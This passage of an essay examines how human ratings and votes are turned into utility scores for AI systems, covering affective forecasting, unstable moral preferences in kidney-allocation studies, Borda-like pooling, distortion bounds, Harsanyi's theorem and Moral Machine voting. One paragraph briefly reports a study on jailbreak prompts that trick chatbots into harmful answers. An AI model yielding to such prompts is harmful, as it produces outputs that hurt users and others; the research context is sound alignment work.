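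A utilitarian would normally rank the two the same way, but the raters behind the training data ranked scenarios by how pleasant they were for the person in them, who here is the one at the lever. The people on the tracks affect the score only through her feelings about them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 3.3 means a 96% chance that a rater would call pulling the lever more pleasant, or at least less unpleasant, for her. This is quite plausible, since she might feel worse about three deaths she could have prevented than about one she caused.

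Calculating the total that a utilitarian cares about would require scoring the event separately for the bystander and for each of the four people on the tracks, then adding the five scores. The scores would need a scale that is comparable between people, which rankings do not provide. The dataset also leaves out ambiguous moral dilemmas, so the model had to extrapolate from everyday events such as sour apples and awkward dates.

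Other scores from the same model are hard to reconcile with the utilitarian reading. Winning $100,000 scored 15.2 and saving a million lives scored 9.338, so the model predicts with more than 99% confidence that a rater would rank the prize higher. Perhaps some people would enjoy the prize more, but the ranking is absurd as a comparison of total well-being.

A small change to the trolley problem would separate the two readings. If the speaker herself is the one person on the side track, pulling the lever still kills one person and saves three, but is now much worse for her. A score that measured the total would still be higher for pulling the lever, while a score that measured how pleasant the outcome is for her should be higher for leaving it alone.

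ETHICS covers right and wrong separately, in the commonsense morality part of the dataset, where workers judged whether a character clearly should not have done something. Those labels train a different model, whose predictions need not agree with the pleasantness scores.

### Predicting a feeling

Even as a measure of pleasantness, the raters' answers are only predictions. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert call the prediction of future feelings affective forecasting. *Asymmetric affective forecasting errors and their correlation with subjective well-being* explains that they define a forecasting error as the difference between the feeling someone expected and the feeling she then had.

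*Ecological Engineering* uses income to illustrate how people overlook their own capacity to adapt. Their choices show a strong preference for higher pay, but once they can meet their basic needs, extra money seems to add less to their happiness than they think.

Such errors don't always change a ranking. If people expected every event to affect them twice as strongly as it does, they would still put the events in the right order. The order can go wrong when they exaggerate the effect of one event more than that of another. Suppose a pay rise lifts someone's mood by five points in the first month and by one point in each of the next eleven, while a quieter flat lifts it by three points every month. Over the year, the pay rise adds 16 points and the flat adds 36. A rater who pictures the first month and assumes the others will be the same will rank the pay rise higher.

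Adaptation should matter little for a sour apple, because the experience is over in a minute. It matters much more for a lottery win or a cancer diagnosis. ETHICS puts all of these on one scale without saying what period the rater should consider, so a rater may rank the diagnosis by how she would feel on the day she hears it or over the years that follow.

To measure the error in people's forecasts of their feelings, researchers need to record both the forecast and the later feeling. Wilson and Gilbert pointed out that most of the early work had recorded only the forecast. *Asymmetric affective forecasting errors* uses data on both from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running survey in which the same people say how satisfied they expect to be with their lives and later say how satisfied they are.

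The ETHICS raters were also forecasting for somebody else, a typical person from the US. In a passage in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people deciding whether to become parents can't evaluate their friends' reports of what it is like without knowing which psychological similarities matter. A score for a typical person has the same limitation, since it could be right on average about having a baby but quite wrong about the person who is asking.

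### Remembering a feeling

Even people who have been through two experiences may choose to repeat the one with more pain. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an experiment in which people held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds and then kept it there for 30 more while the water slowly warmed to 15 °C, which was still painful for most of them but distinctly less so. Later they chose which trial to repeat, and a significant majority chose the longer one (69%, according to the web page *Duration Neglect*).

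The longer trial contains everything in the shorter one plus another half minute of pain, so it has more pain however one adds it up. Much like the colonoscopy patients who had the extra minute, these people misjudged the experience from memory, even though both groups had felt the pain themselves.

Someone who reads descriptions of the two cold-water trials side by side might well choose better than someone who remembers them, because the descriptions mention the extra thirty seconds, which most readers would probably prefer to avoid. A forecast could then be closer to lived experience than a memory is. But a rater who has to imagine a long illness or a dull holiday presumably draws on memories of similar episodes, which may already underweight how long they lasted.

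Given these results, a designer has to decide what pleasantness should mean. If it is the sum of what a patient feels from moment to moment, doctors should stop as soon as they can, but if it includes how she will remember the procedure, a gentler ending has some value. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, considers whether physicians should add an interval of diminishing pain and argues that the experiments create no serious ethical dilemma. Even someone who counts only felt pain could favour the extra minute if a milder memory made patients more willing to return for a check-up that spared them worse pain later. The benefit would then come from avoiding the later pain, and the longer procedure itself would be no more pleasant.

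### Choosing something other than happiness

People sometimes choose the option they expect to make them less happy. For *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues surveyed 2,699 people about hypothetical decisions. The respondents were 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 American adults in a nationally representative telephone survey and 633 students at Cornell University. One decision was between an $80,000 job that allows about 7.5 hours of sleep and a $140,000 job that has unusual hours and allows about 6. Respondents said which job they thought would give them a happier life as a whole and which they thought they would choose.

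Respondents' choices matched their expectations of happiness 83% of the time on average. The figure ranged from well below 50% to above 95%, depending on the scenario, the respondents and the wording. Expected happiness was by far the best single predictor of choice, but a model that predicted these people's expectations of happiness perfectly would still get about one in six of their choices wrong.

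The mismatches followed a pattern, so carelessness doesn't explain the whole gap. When one option offered more money, people were more likely to choose it than to predict that it would make them happier. After controlling for expected happiness, the considerations that helped explain choices most were a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness, and social status. Benjamin and colleagues repeated the survey with some respondents weeks or months later to estimate how much of the mismatch came from inconsistent answers, and both main results held up.

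Bad forecasting can't fully explain the preference for money, because some people chose the better-paid job while predicting that they would be happier in the other one. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* questions whether such choices are really mistakes. People may simply want other things besides happiness. Benjamin and colleagues said that their data could not show which method best reveals what people prefer. The choices were also hypothetical, and someone who says she would take the job that allows more sleep may choose differently when offered a real contract.

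Choice and expected happiness matched least often in scenarios modelled on what the students considered important decisions in their own lives. A score built on happiness may therefore predict people's choice of lunch fairly well but their choice of career less well. The ETHICS question may predict choices even less well, because it asks about pleasantness, which is a narrower idea than a happier life. In the survey, a question about satisfaction with life predicted choices better than two questions about happiness did.

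### Changing one's answer

The third question, which option is right, has its own difficulty. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked the same people moral questions over two weeks. Each question described two patients who needed a kidney, and participants chose who should get the only one available. Participants had up to ten sessions of sixty questions, and six pairs of patients appeared in every session. The researchers switched the patients' positions and shuffled the order of their features to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise.

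In the larger of the two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse. They chose their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on three pairs with an obvious answer, and between 86% and 88% of the time on three contested pairs. Only five of the 52 were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

Stability measures how often a person gave whichever answer she gave more often, so it can't fall below 50%. Someone who tossed a coin at each of twenty showings would score about 59% on average, which makes a stability of 86% less impressive than it sounds. Still, the participants clearly weren't answering at random. In one contested pair, patient A would gain ten years of life and patient B twenty, but A had waited longer and had an elderly dependent. A received 52.9% of the choices, and the average participant gave her usual answer 86.4% of the time. The split therefore came mostly from people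 who disagreed with each other fairly steadily.

Haste is a poor explanation for the changed answers. On the same pair, participants took 13.7 seconds on average over the answers that broke with their usual choice and 9.1 seconds over the others. Boerstler and colleagues found better support for the idea that people waver on close calls. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's answers, with a weight β for each feature of a patient:

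log [P(A chosen) / P(B chosen)] = Σ β × (A's value − B's value)

The sum includes features such as years of life gained and years on the waiting list. On the contested pairs, participants were more consistent when the two patients' sums, calculated with each participant's own weights, were further apart (a correlation of 0.43).

The Bradley–Terry model already allows for this kind of wavering, but close calls are also the most informative answers. If a participant always picks the patient who is ahead on every feature, researchers can't tell from her choices how many years of life she would trade for a dependent. They learn this from close calls, where her answer may be different tomorrow.

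Some people also seem to change how they decide from one session to the next. When Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs of patients. Some of the disagreement is noise, since even an artificial participant who followed one fixed rule reached only 88.6% agreement between sessions. The evidence for real change is the difference between these two figures. Models of two different people agreed on 73.4% of pairs, but that figure is not quite comparable with the 79.6%, because those models learned from all of a person's sessions and so contained less noise than the single-session models, which each learned from about sixty answers.

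### Moral change or noise

A person may change an answer by mistake or because they have reconsidered. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish the two in a larger group of 404 people who completed at least three sessions of kidney choices. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

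The researchers divided the participants by whether their answers were steady and whether the models fitted to each of their sessions were steady. On both measures, 147 people fell in the steadier half and 153 in the less steady half. Over time, the steadier people relied more on the feature they already considered most important. The less steady people kept using many features and weighted them quite differently from session to session.

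This strongly affected how well a learned score worked. Models based on the Bradley–Terry approach, trained separately for each participant, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest. Predictions for the least steady group also tended to get worse the more questions had passed since training. Average accuracy would hide how much better the model represents some people's views than others'.

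Participants may have relied increasingly on one feature because they were getting tired and cutting corners, in which case their early answers are the better guide to what they think. They may instead have been working out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers the better guide. The record of who chose which patient is consistent with both explanations, and *Moral Change or Noise?* concludes that choices alone can't show which is correct.

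It is unclear how much of this applies to pleasantness scores, because both studies asked moral questions about life and death. The labels in ETHICS are probably more stable than those for contested kidney choices, because ETHICS kept only pairs on which most workers agreed, and widely shared answers were very stable in the kidney studies. But a machine that acts in the world will also have to score pairs on which people agree less.

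### How people reason about a kidney

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed twenty members of the US public about similar choices and asked them to explain their thinking. Much of what the participants said is hard to express as a weighted sum.

In a weighted sum, a second dependent adds as much to a patient's score as the first. One participant rejected this, saying that the suffering is enormous whether one child or two lose a parent, so it matters only whether a patient has any dependents. Others had heard that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, so they gave weight to time on the waiting list only after about five years. Half of the twenty participants used thresholds or similar adjustments. Features also interacted. For example, two participants said that dependents matter only if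 they are young.

Many participants set aside small differences and then decided by a single feature. Faced with the same hard pair, one participant decided by years of life gained and another by time on the waiting list. Most of those who liked the idea of weighting each feature could rank the features by importance but not give them precise weights.

Some of their reasons had little to do with results. Several participants wanted to give lower priority to patients with a record of serious crime or irresponsible behaviour, and others thought it unfair to consider obesity when it was outside a patient's control. A utility function can include a penalty for a criminal record, but we can't tell from the number whether it represents a prediction about the patient's future or a judgement about what she deserves. One participant chose a patient for the sake of the patient's child and added, "I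 wouldn't sleep well after making this decision," so the choice that seemed right to that participant was clearly unpleasant to make.

### Asking better questions

Researchers have proposed several remedies for unstable and poorly modelled answers, but none of them corrects for asking the wrong question. Asking raters ten times which outcome is more pleasant gives a more reliable answer about pleasantness but no information about the four people on the tracks.

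The simplest remedy for unstable answers is to ask each question more than once. Boerstler and colleagues think a single survey is good enough where 80% to 90% stability will do, as in a choice between a candy bar and a piece of fruit, but that policies on matters like kidney allocation should not rest on studies that never check whether answers change. Repeated answers, unlike a single one, also allow an estimate of how often a given person would choose A, which is what the Bradley–Terry model predicts. But repetition demands a lot of raters, and only 29 of the 82 people recruited for the larger study answered every question. It also can't distinguish a rater who is indifferent between two patients from one who is torn, though an "I can't decide" option might help.

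Richer models address the problem of thresholds and interactions. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) describes models that first transform each feature, much as a person might treat one dependent and two as the same, and then compare the patients. It tested them on data from real participants and from five simulated decision-makers, each following a different rule of the kind people report using. The models were highly accurate and revealed more about how decisions were reached than logistic models or decision trees did. The simulated cases are an easier test, however, because a program that follows a fixed rule doesn't vary its answers through fatigue or second thoughts. A general neural network can also fit thresholds, but it is much harder to check whether its method resembles the participant's reasoning.

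*Moral Change or Noise?* favours collecting reasons alongside choices, and the interviews show why this could work. One participant first said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't matter, but later gave them weight. The participant explained that they had come to see working hours as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Without that explanation, this reasoned change of mind would look like noise in a table of choices.

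Asking participants for reasons can also change the answers those reasons are meant to explain. Two participants changed their view of whether dependents matter when the interviewer asked them to explain it. Many also confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide. An interviewer can ask which one they mean, but a form with two boxes doesn't allow follow-up questions.

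## Combining many people's judgements into one score

Even if every rater understood the question and answered it consistently, raters would still disagree. Suppose a hundred people compare two options, A and B. Sixty slightly prefer A, with a utility of 1 for A and 0 for B. The other forty strongly prefer B, with a utility of 5 for B and 0 for A. If utilities can be added across people at all, the totals are 60 for A and 200 for B.

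If sixty people vote for A and forty for B on a form with two boxes, the form records their choices but not how much they have at stake. Gaps between Bradley–Terry scores are log odds, so a score fitted to the pooled votes puts A ahead by ln(60/40), or about 0.41, even if the forty have five times as much at stake.

A strict agreement filter would probably drop the pair A and B, because people split 60–40 on it. The Video to Valence rule, which required eight of nine raters to agree, would exclude a pair with that split about 93% of the time. The looser ETHICS rule would keep it slightly more than half the time. Dropping the pair avoids a misleading label, but the model then has to score A and B from what it learned about other pairs.

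In the example so far, people always vote for the option they prefer. If they waver on close calls, as participants in the kidney studies did, their votes carry some information about how strong their preferences are. Suppose each person votes according to her own Bradley–Terry model. The sixty then vote for A only 73% of the time, while the forty almost always vote for B, so B wins with about 56% of the votes. But if everyone's answers depended twice as sharply on utility, A would win again with 53%. More consistent answers would make the pooled result worse, because the only evidence that the sixty care little is that they sometimes vote for B.

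### Why pooled scores follow the Borda count

With more than two options, the combined score depends on which options are on the list. It can also depend on what *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls hidden context, meaning anything that affects raters' answers but that the model never sees, such as who the rater is, which instructions she followed or a momentary lapse. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on the pooled votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts the students who need the money.

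Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a pooled Bradley–Terry score ranks options by their Borda count, which is an option's average share of the vote against the other options. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent pairs and a model that can give any option any score. The reason is fairly simple. Write p(a, b) for the share of people who vote for a over b. At the best fit, each option's predicted wins match its actual wins:

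Σ σ(U(a) − U(b)) = Σ p(a, b), summing over the other options b

An option with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual wins. (Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores, which keeps them finite and doesn't change the order.)

With a third option, C, added to the opening example, the sixty rank the options A, B, C from best to worst, and the forty rank them B, C, A.

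| | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now comes first, with a fitted score about 0.3 higher than A's. That implies that 58% of people would choose B over A, but only 40% do. The order changed because the list now includes C, which everyone ranks below B, so B wins every comparison with C. Nobody's preference between A and B has changed. If everyone had ranked C just below A, A would have benefited instead. Whoever writes the scenarios can therefore affect the ranking without changing anyone's answers.

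In this case the pooled score happens to pick the option with the higher total. But the same votes could come from people with quite different utilities. Suppose A, B and C are worth 5, 1 and 0 to each of the sixty, and 0, 2 and 1 to each of the forty. B still has the highest pooled score, even though the totals are now 300 for A, 140 for B and 40 for C. A majority vote on each pair would have put all three in the right order. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such votes, however many it has.

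The Borda count can also be understood as an average of percentiles. For each person, it replaces an option's utility with the option's percentile in that person's ranking, then averages the percentiles across people. A huge preference therefore counts no more than a slight one if both span the same number of places. This doesn't harm the overall ranking when people's utilities scatter around the average in the same way for every option, but it can when an option such as a night at the opera divides people much more than a night at home.

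Borda voting also rewards dishonesty. If the sixty pretend to prefer C to B, the Borda counts become 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, so A wins. Raters who know how the score works have a reason to exaggerate their dislike of a popular rival to their favourite.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a range of possible scores to each option instead of one number. They tested this on comparisons of chatbot answers, half judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. Differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness judgements alone and 77% for the harmlessness judgements alone, but only 53% when the two sets were combined. This drop revealed the disagreement between the two sets, even though the combined data didn't record which criterion each judgement used.

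The ranges also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary score fitted to the mixed labels preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. Ranking answers by the bottom end of their range cut this to 13% in the better of two versions, but accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Ranking this way would be less desirable where the strongest objection comes from someone with an extreme view, a danger Siththaranjan and colleagues mention.

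### How much average utility a vote can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured how large the loss in average utility can be. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of what the method chooses, so a distortion of 1 is perfect. In their model, every utility lies between 0 and 1, and each person votes for x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where a larger β means more consistent answers.

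The opening example fits this model if we divide all its utilities by 5, which makes the average utility 0.12 for A and 0.4 for B. Once β exceeds about 8, A wins the vote, and the group gets less than a third of the average utility it would have had with B.

Some loss is unavoidable. Gölz and colleagues describe a small minority for whom one option is worth 1 and the rest nothing, and a majority for whom that option is worth nothing and the rest very little. They choose the group sizes so that every pair of options splits the vote exactly in half. If each person compares only one pair, no method can tell which option the minority needs, even with infinitely many voters. The distortion of any method can therefore be as high as

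(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many options. The formula compares the slope of σ at zero, where slight preferences lie, with its average slope from zero to β. Because the curve flattens, a strong preference moves the vote by less than its strength would warrant.

| β | Lowest worst-case distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit proved for pooled Bradley–Terry scores |
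|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

A voting rule called maximal lotteries achieves the lowest figure. It picks an option at random, with probabilities set so that no other option or mixture of options would beat the result on average in a head-to-head vote. Chatbot developers can use a version of it called Nash learning from human feedback. The more usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains the chatbot on a pooled reward model. It can do much worse than the table suggests, because developers normally also keep the trained chatbot close to an earlier version. Under that restriction, its worst-case distortion grows exponentially with β, while Nash learning's guarantee still holds.

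People often compare options that the chatbot can rarely produce. Fitting the pooled score closely to comparisons that involve these options makes it less accurate on the comparisons the chatbot will face.

These are worst cases, and results on ordinary data may be much better. A good average can also hide very poor results for one group, a problem that *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) addresses.

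Timing people's answers may be an easy way to learn how strong their preferences are, since people tend to decide faster when they care more about the difference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that, in a model where utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, combining choices with response times brings the distortion down to 1 as the data grow. Choices alone can't do this even with unlimited data. Real response times also depend on reading speed and distraction, so the practical gain is likely to be smaller.

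### Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities

Distortion is a fault only if average utility is the right target. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem that seems to support this target without assuming utilitarianism. It has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences between gambles follow expected utility, with some utility function U₁, U₂ and so on.
2. The preferences used for the group's decisions also follow expected utility, with some function W.
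3. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the group's preferences are indifferent too.

It follows that W is a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant: W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c.

We can show this by describing each gamble as a list of its expected utilities, one for each person. Two gambles with the same list have the same W by the third premise, so W depends only on the list. If a fair coin toss decides between two gambles, each person's expected utility is halfway between her expected utilities for the two, and W is also halfway between its two values by the second premise. Other probabilities give the corresponding weighted averages. A function of the list that averages in this way for every mixture must be a weighted sum of the expected utilities plus a constant.

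For example, let W be 0 when neither the phone's owner nor her partner gets anything, 3 when only the owner gets one unit of utility, and 2 when only the partner does. Tossing a coin to decide which of them gets one unit has a W of 2.5 and gives each of them half a unit on average. Every other way of giving them half a unit each must also have a W of 2.5, which is 3 × ½ + 2 × ½.

If the group must also prefer any change that benefits someone and harms nobody, the weights have to be positive wherever such changes are possible. The theorem doesn't fix their size, so equal weights need a further argument. It also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. The premise that a group should evaluate gambles the way a single person would is more controversial, and it bears on whether it is just to add utilities across people, which is discussed later.

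The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection. They argued that even if all the premises are true, the sum need not be a sum of well-being, because Harsanyi's utilities represent preferences between gambles and well-being may have its own scale. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of her well-being, which makes her cautious about risking it. One option gives the owner a well-being of 100 and her partner 0, and another gives them 36 each. The first option has the higher total well-being (100 against 72), but the second has the higher total utility (12 against 10).

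| | Total well-being | Total of Harsanyi's utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 100 for the owner, 0 for the partner | 100 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| 36 each | 72 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

A group that adds the square roots of people's well-being satisfies every premise of the theorem but still chooses the option with less total well-being, so someone could accept the theorem and reject utilitarianism.

Harsanyi held that the risks a person will take for something show how much she wants it, so his utilities measure strength of desire. But a person may turn down a gamble because she is cautious, and we can't tell caution from weak desire from her choices alone. John Broome offers a deeper defence, suggesting that we have no prior scale of good precise enough for comparisons such as "100 against 36", and that weighing uncertain prospects gives such quantities their meaning. If so, there is no separate scale that the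 utilities could fail to match.

Another reply is mathematical and applies to people who already rank outcomes without risk by total well-being. If they also accept Harsanyi's premises, they can't use the square roots, because adding those up ranks the options in the table differently from adding up well-being. When people's levels of well-being can vary freely, total weighted utility and total well-being always give the same ranking only if each person's weighted utility rises linearly with her well-being, at the same rate for everyone. This makes the utilitarian's position consistent, but gives nobody else a reason to adopt it.

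For a pleasantness score, the objection seems to me stronger than Broome's defence. A designer who wants to predict how an experience feels is assuming that feelings have a scale that doesn't depend on choices between gambles. The ETHICS rankings also involved no gambles, so they don't supply the utilities that the theorem needs.

### Putting two people on one scale

Before adding people's utilities together, the designer also has to decide how large one person's unit of utility is compared with another's. In the table, the phone's owner wants to wake early, but her partner wants her to sleep longer.

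| | Owner | Partner | Total | Partner, doubled | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early alarm | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Let her sleep | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Doubling the partner's utilities leaves all his preferences as they were but reverses the total.

A common way to put people's scores on the same scale is to set each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1 before adding them. Suppose a machine can either sound an alarm, which its owner prefers, or let her sleep on, which her partner prefers. Both options total 1, so they tie. If the machine can also wake the owner with a vibrating wristband, which she scores at 0.6 and her partner at 0.7, the wristband wins with 1.3. Now add a siren. The owner gives it 0.5, but her partner hates it so much that the gap between the siren and sleeping on is five times the gap between the alarm and sleeping on. Rescaling raises the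 partner's score for the alarm from 0 to 0.8 and for the wristband from 0.7 to 0.94. The alarm now beats the wristband by 1.8 to 1.54, although neither person has changed their mind about the original three options.

| | Owner | Partner, rescaled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early alarm | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Wristband | 0.6 | 0.94 | 1.54 |
| Let her sleep | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Siren | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

With the siren on the list, the early alarm wins. Both people prefer the early alarm to the siren, so neither would choose the siren, but including it compresses the partner's other preferences into a fifth of the scale. The Borda count has a similar weakness because it also gives everyone the same range and depends on which options are listed.

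One can defend a common range as a way to give everyone an equal say, but it is harder to defend as a measure of well-being, because it treats someone who barely cares the same as someone whose health is at stake. In the opening example, this rule gives each of the sixty a 1 for A and each of the forty a 1 for B, so A wins by 60 to 40. The rule discards how much each person cares, which was also missing from the votes.

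### The Moral Machine voting system

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed a way to hold votes on dilemmas nobody has seen before. They used answers from about 1.3 million visitors to Moral Machine, a website where people decide whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The site later collected nearly 40 million data points, according to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022).

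The system describes each outcome by a list of features x, such as how many people die and whether they were crossing legally. It then fits a separate Thurstonian model to each voter. In voter i's model, an outcome's utility has mean βᵢ · x, where βᵢ is the voter's list of weights, and a variance that is the same for all voters.

Running a million models during an accident would take too long, so the system averages their weights into one summary model, β̄. When a new dilemma arises, this model predicts how often voters would rank the outcomes in each possible order, and a voting rule uses these predictions to choose an outcome.

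Noothigattu and colleagues' guarantee concerns this last step. Outcome a swap-dominates outcome b if every ranking with a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with a and b exchanged. In the summary model, the outcome with the highest β̄ · x swap-dominates all the others, so the Borda count and several other well-known voting rules will choose it. The car can therefore skip the vote and choose the outcome with the highest score. Unlike in the siren example, adding another outcome won't reverse the order of two existing ones.

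The guarantee doesn't cover what the real voters would have chosen, because the system averages their weights and so behaves much more like a sum of utilities than a vote. Suppose a dilemma depends on one feature, to which sixty voters give a weight of 1 and forty give −5. The average is −1.4, so the summary model chooses the option the forty prefer, although the sixty would win a real vote.

The units of that sum are also odd. The model assumes the same variation for everyone, so a voter who answers more predictably gets larger weights and has more influence on the average. Someone who cares deeply but feels torn may count for less than someone who applies a simple rule without much thought.

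This makes it hard to accept the claim, which *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) quotes from a related study, that the method "ensures global utility maximization". At most, the method maximises a sum of fitted utilities in these units. The 2019 paper also objects that a decision can be credible to voters without being ethical.

### Averaging weights for heart transplants

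Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) used a similar average in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, and reported much more about the people whose judgements it combined. They asked people to compare the results of whole allocation systems instead of choosing between patients. In one comparison, the first system had 10.4 years of life gained per donor heart and 67.4% survival on the waiting list, while the second had 9.7 years and 53.5%. The first system gave transplants to fewer socio-economically disadvantaged patients (57.2% against 62.6%).

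Each answer ruled out some possible weights for the six outcomes, and the program chose its next question to narrow down the rest. The 26 people who finished, all from academic communities, answered about 40 questions each. Their fitted weights predicted 75.8% of their answers to ten further questions, or 80.0% excluding the pairs they had found too close to decide between. Three language models, given the earlier answers and the reasons some participants had written, did no better than the weighted sums.

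Zilberstein and colleagues scaled each person's weights to add up to 1 and took the average.

| Outcome | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Share of patients who get a transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate for biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 | 0.16 |
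| Transplant rate for socio-economically disadvantaged patients | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Distance the heart travels | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Biologically disadvantaged patients are those with blood type O or with antibodies that make a match harder to find. The spread of 0.16 around an average of 0.10 suggests that a few participants cared about them a great deal and most cared rather little, which the average alone doesn't show.

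Scaling each person's weights to add up to 1 gives everyone an equal say, but it is one choice among several. While eliciting the weights, the program also used a version in which their squares add up to 1. Both versions represent the same preferences for a single person, but they can produce different preferences when averaged across people. Suppose one person cares only about years of life, and another cares equally about years of life and survival. The average treats years of life as 3 times as important as survival if the weights add up to 1, but only about 2.4 times as important if their squares do. A policy that gave up 2.7 units of survival for each unit of years of life would therefore look good on the first average and bad on the second.

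The researchers then trained an allocation policy to maximise the averaged score, and simulated it on American data from April to December 2019. It reached 95% of the score that perfect knowledge of the future would have allowed, compared with 66% for the current US policy. The optimisation is impressive, but the 95% is no evidence that the weights are right, because the policy was evaluated on the same score it was trained to maximise. A much simpler policy, which gives each heart to the patient with the most predicted years of life to gain, reached 92%, so most of the improvement over the current policy didn't require the finer details of what the 26 people wanted.

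### When every judgement agrees and the total does not

If every participant's score is higher for one heart policy than for another, the average score is higher too. This is an instance of the weak Pareto principle, which requires a combined ranking to put x above y whenever every individual ranking does. A fairly natural change to the weights can make the combined score violate this principle.

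Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, combine numerical scores from ethical theories instead of individual raters. Each theory scores every action and has a weight, which can represent the share of people who support the theory. Szabo and Modgil argue that the weights should also depend on context, because a theory that relies on long calculations deserves less trust when there is no time to do them.

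Szabo and Modgil's example is a small firefighting robot in a hospital during a blockade. It can save either scarce insulin in the left room, which many patients may need, or an unconscious patient in the right room. Under act utilitarianism, the robot calculates the consequences of each action. Under two-level utilitarianism, it follows a rule where one applies, in this case to save lives, and calculates otherwise. The two theories start with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Because the robot calculates badly, Szabo and Modgil cut the weight of each judgement that depends on calculation to a tenth of its starting value, then rescale the weights for each room so that they add up to 1.

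| | Weight, left room | Score, left room | Weight, right room | Score, right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.60 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.40 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The left room is better under both theories, but the robot goes right. If the robot had used the starting weights for both rooms, the right room would have scored only 1.2.

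Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen with a broad class of methods. They assume that the context can produce any set of weights, separately for each action. They also assume that the method is responsive, meaning that if one theory scores x higher than another theory scores y, some weights will put x ahead of y. Two-level utilitarianism gives the right room a score of 3 and act utilitarianism gives the left room a score of 1, so shifting weight towards those two scores is enough to put the right room ahead. Methods that ignore context and take a weighted average with fixed weights never have this problem.

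They compare the result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within groups reverses when the groups are combined. The standard example is admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. Men had a higher overall admission rate even though women did as well or better in most departments, because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Similarly, the averages for the robot's left and right rooms come from differently weighted mixtures of theories.

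Szabo and Modgil don't see the violation as a problem and think it shows the limits of methods that ignore context. I find this hard to accept in the robot's case. Doubts about a calculation should make us less sure that the left room is better, but they don't give us a reason to think the right room is better when both theories rank it lower. The right room wins only because the adjustment almost removes a score of 0 from its average while leaving a score of 1 in the left room's average. A designer could still respond to context by adjusting the weights once for each decision and using them for both rooms, and the robot would then go left whatever those weights were.

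### Ruling options out before adding scores

Some disagreements may call for limits on what the group can choose, whether or not people's scores are added into a total. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask each person to score the options and mark the ones they find acceptable. The researchers then look for reasons to exclude an option: too few people accept it, it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option is available.

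To protect minorities, the method lets a group block an option if none of its members accepts it and they all prefer the same, sufficiently large set of other options. For a group that makes up 40% of the population, that set must contain more than 60% of all the options. With ten options, the forty people in the opening example could block A by agreeing that it was unacceptable and that the same seven options were better.

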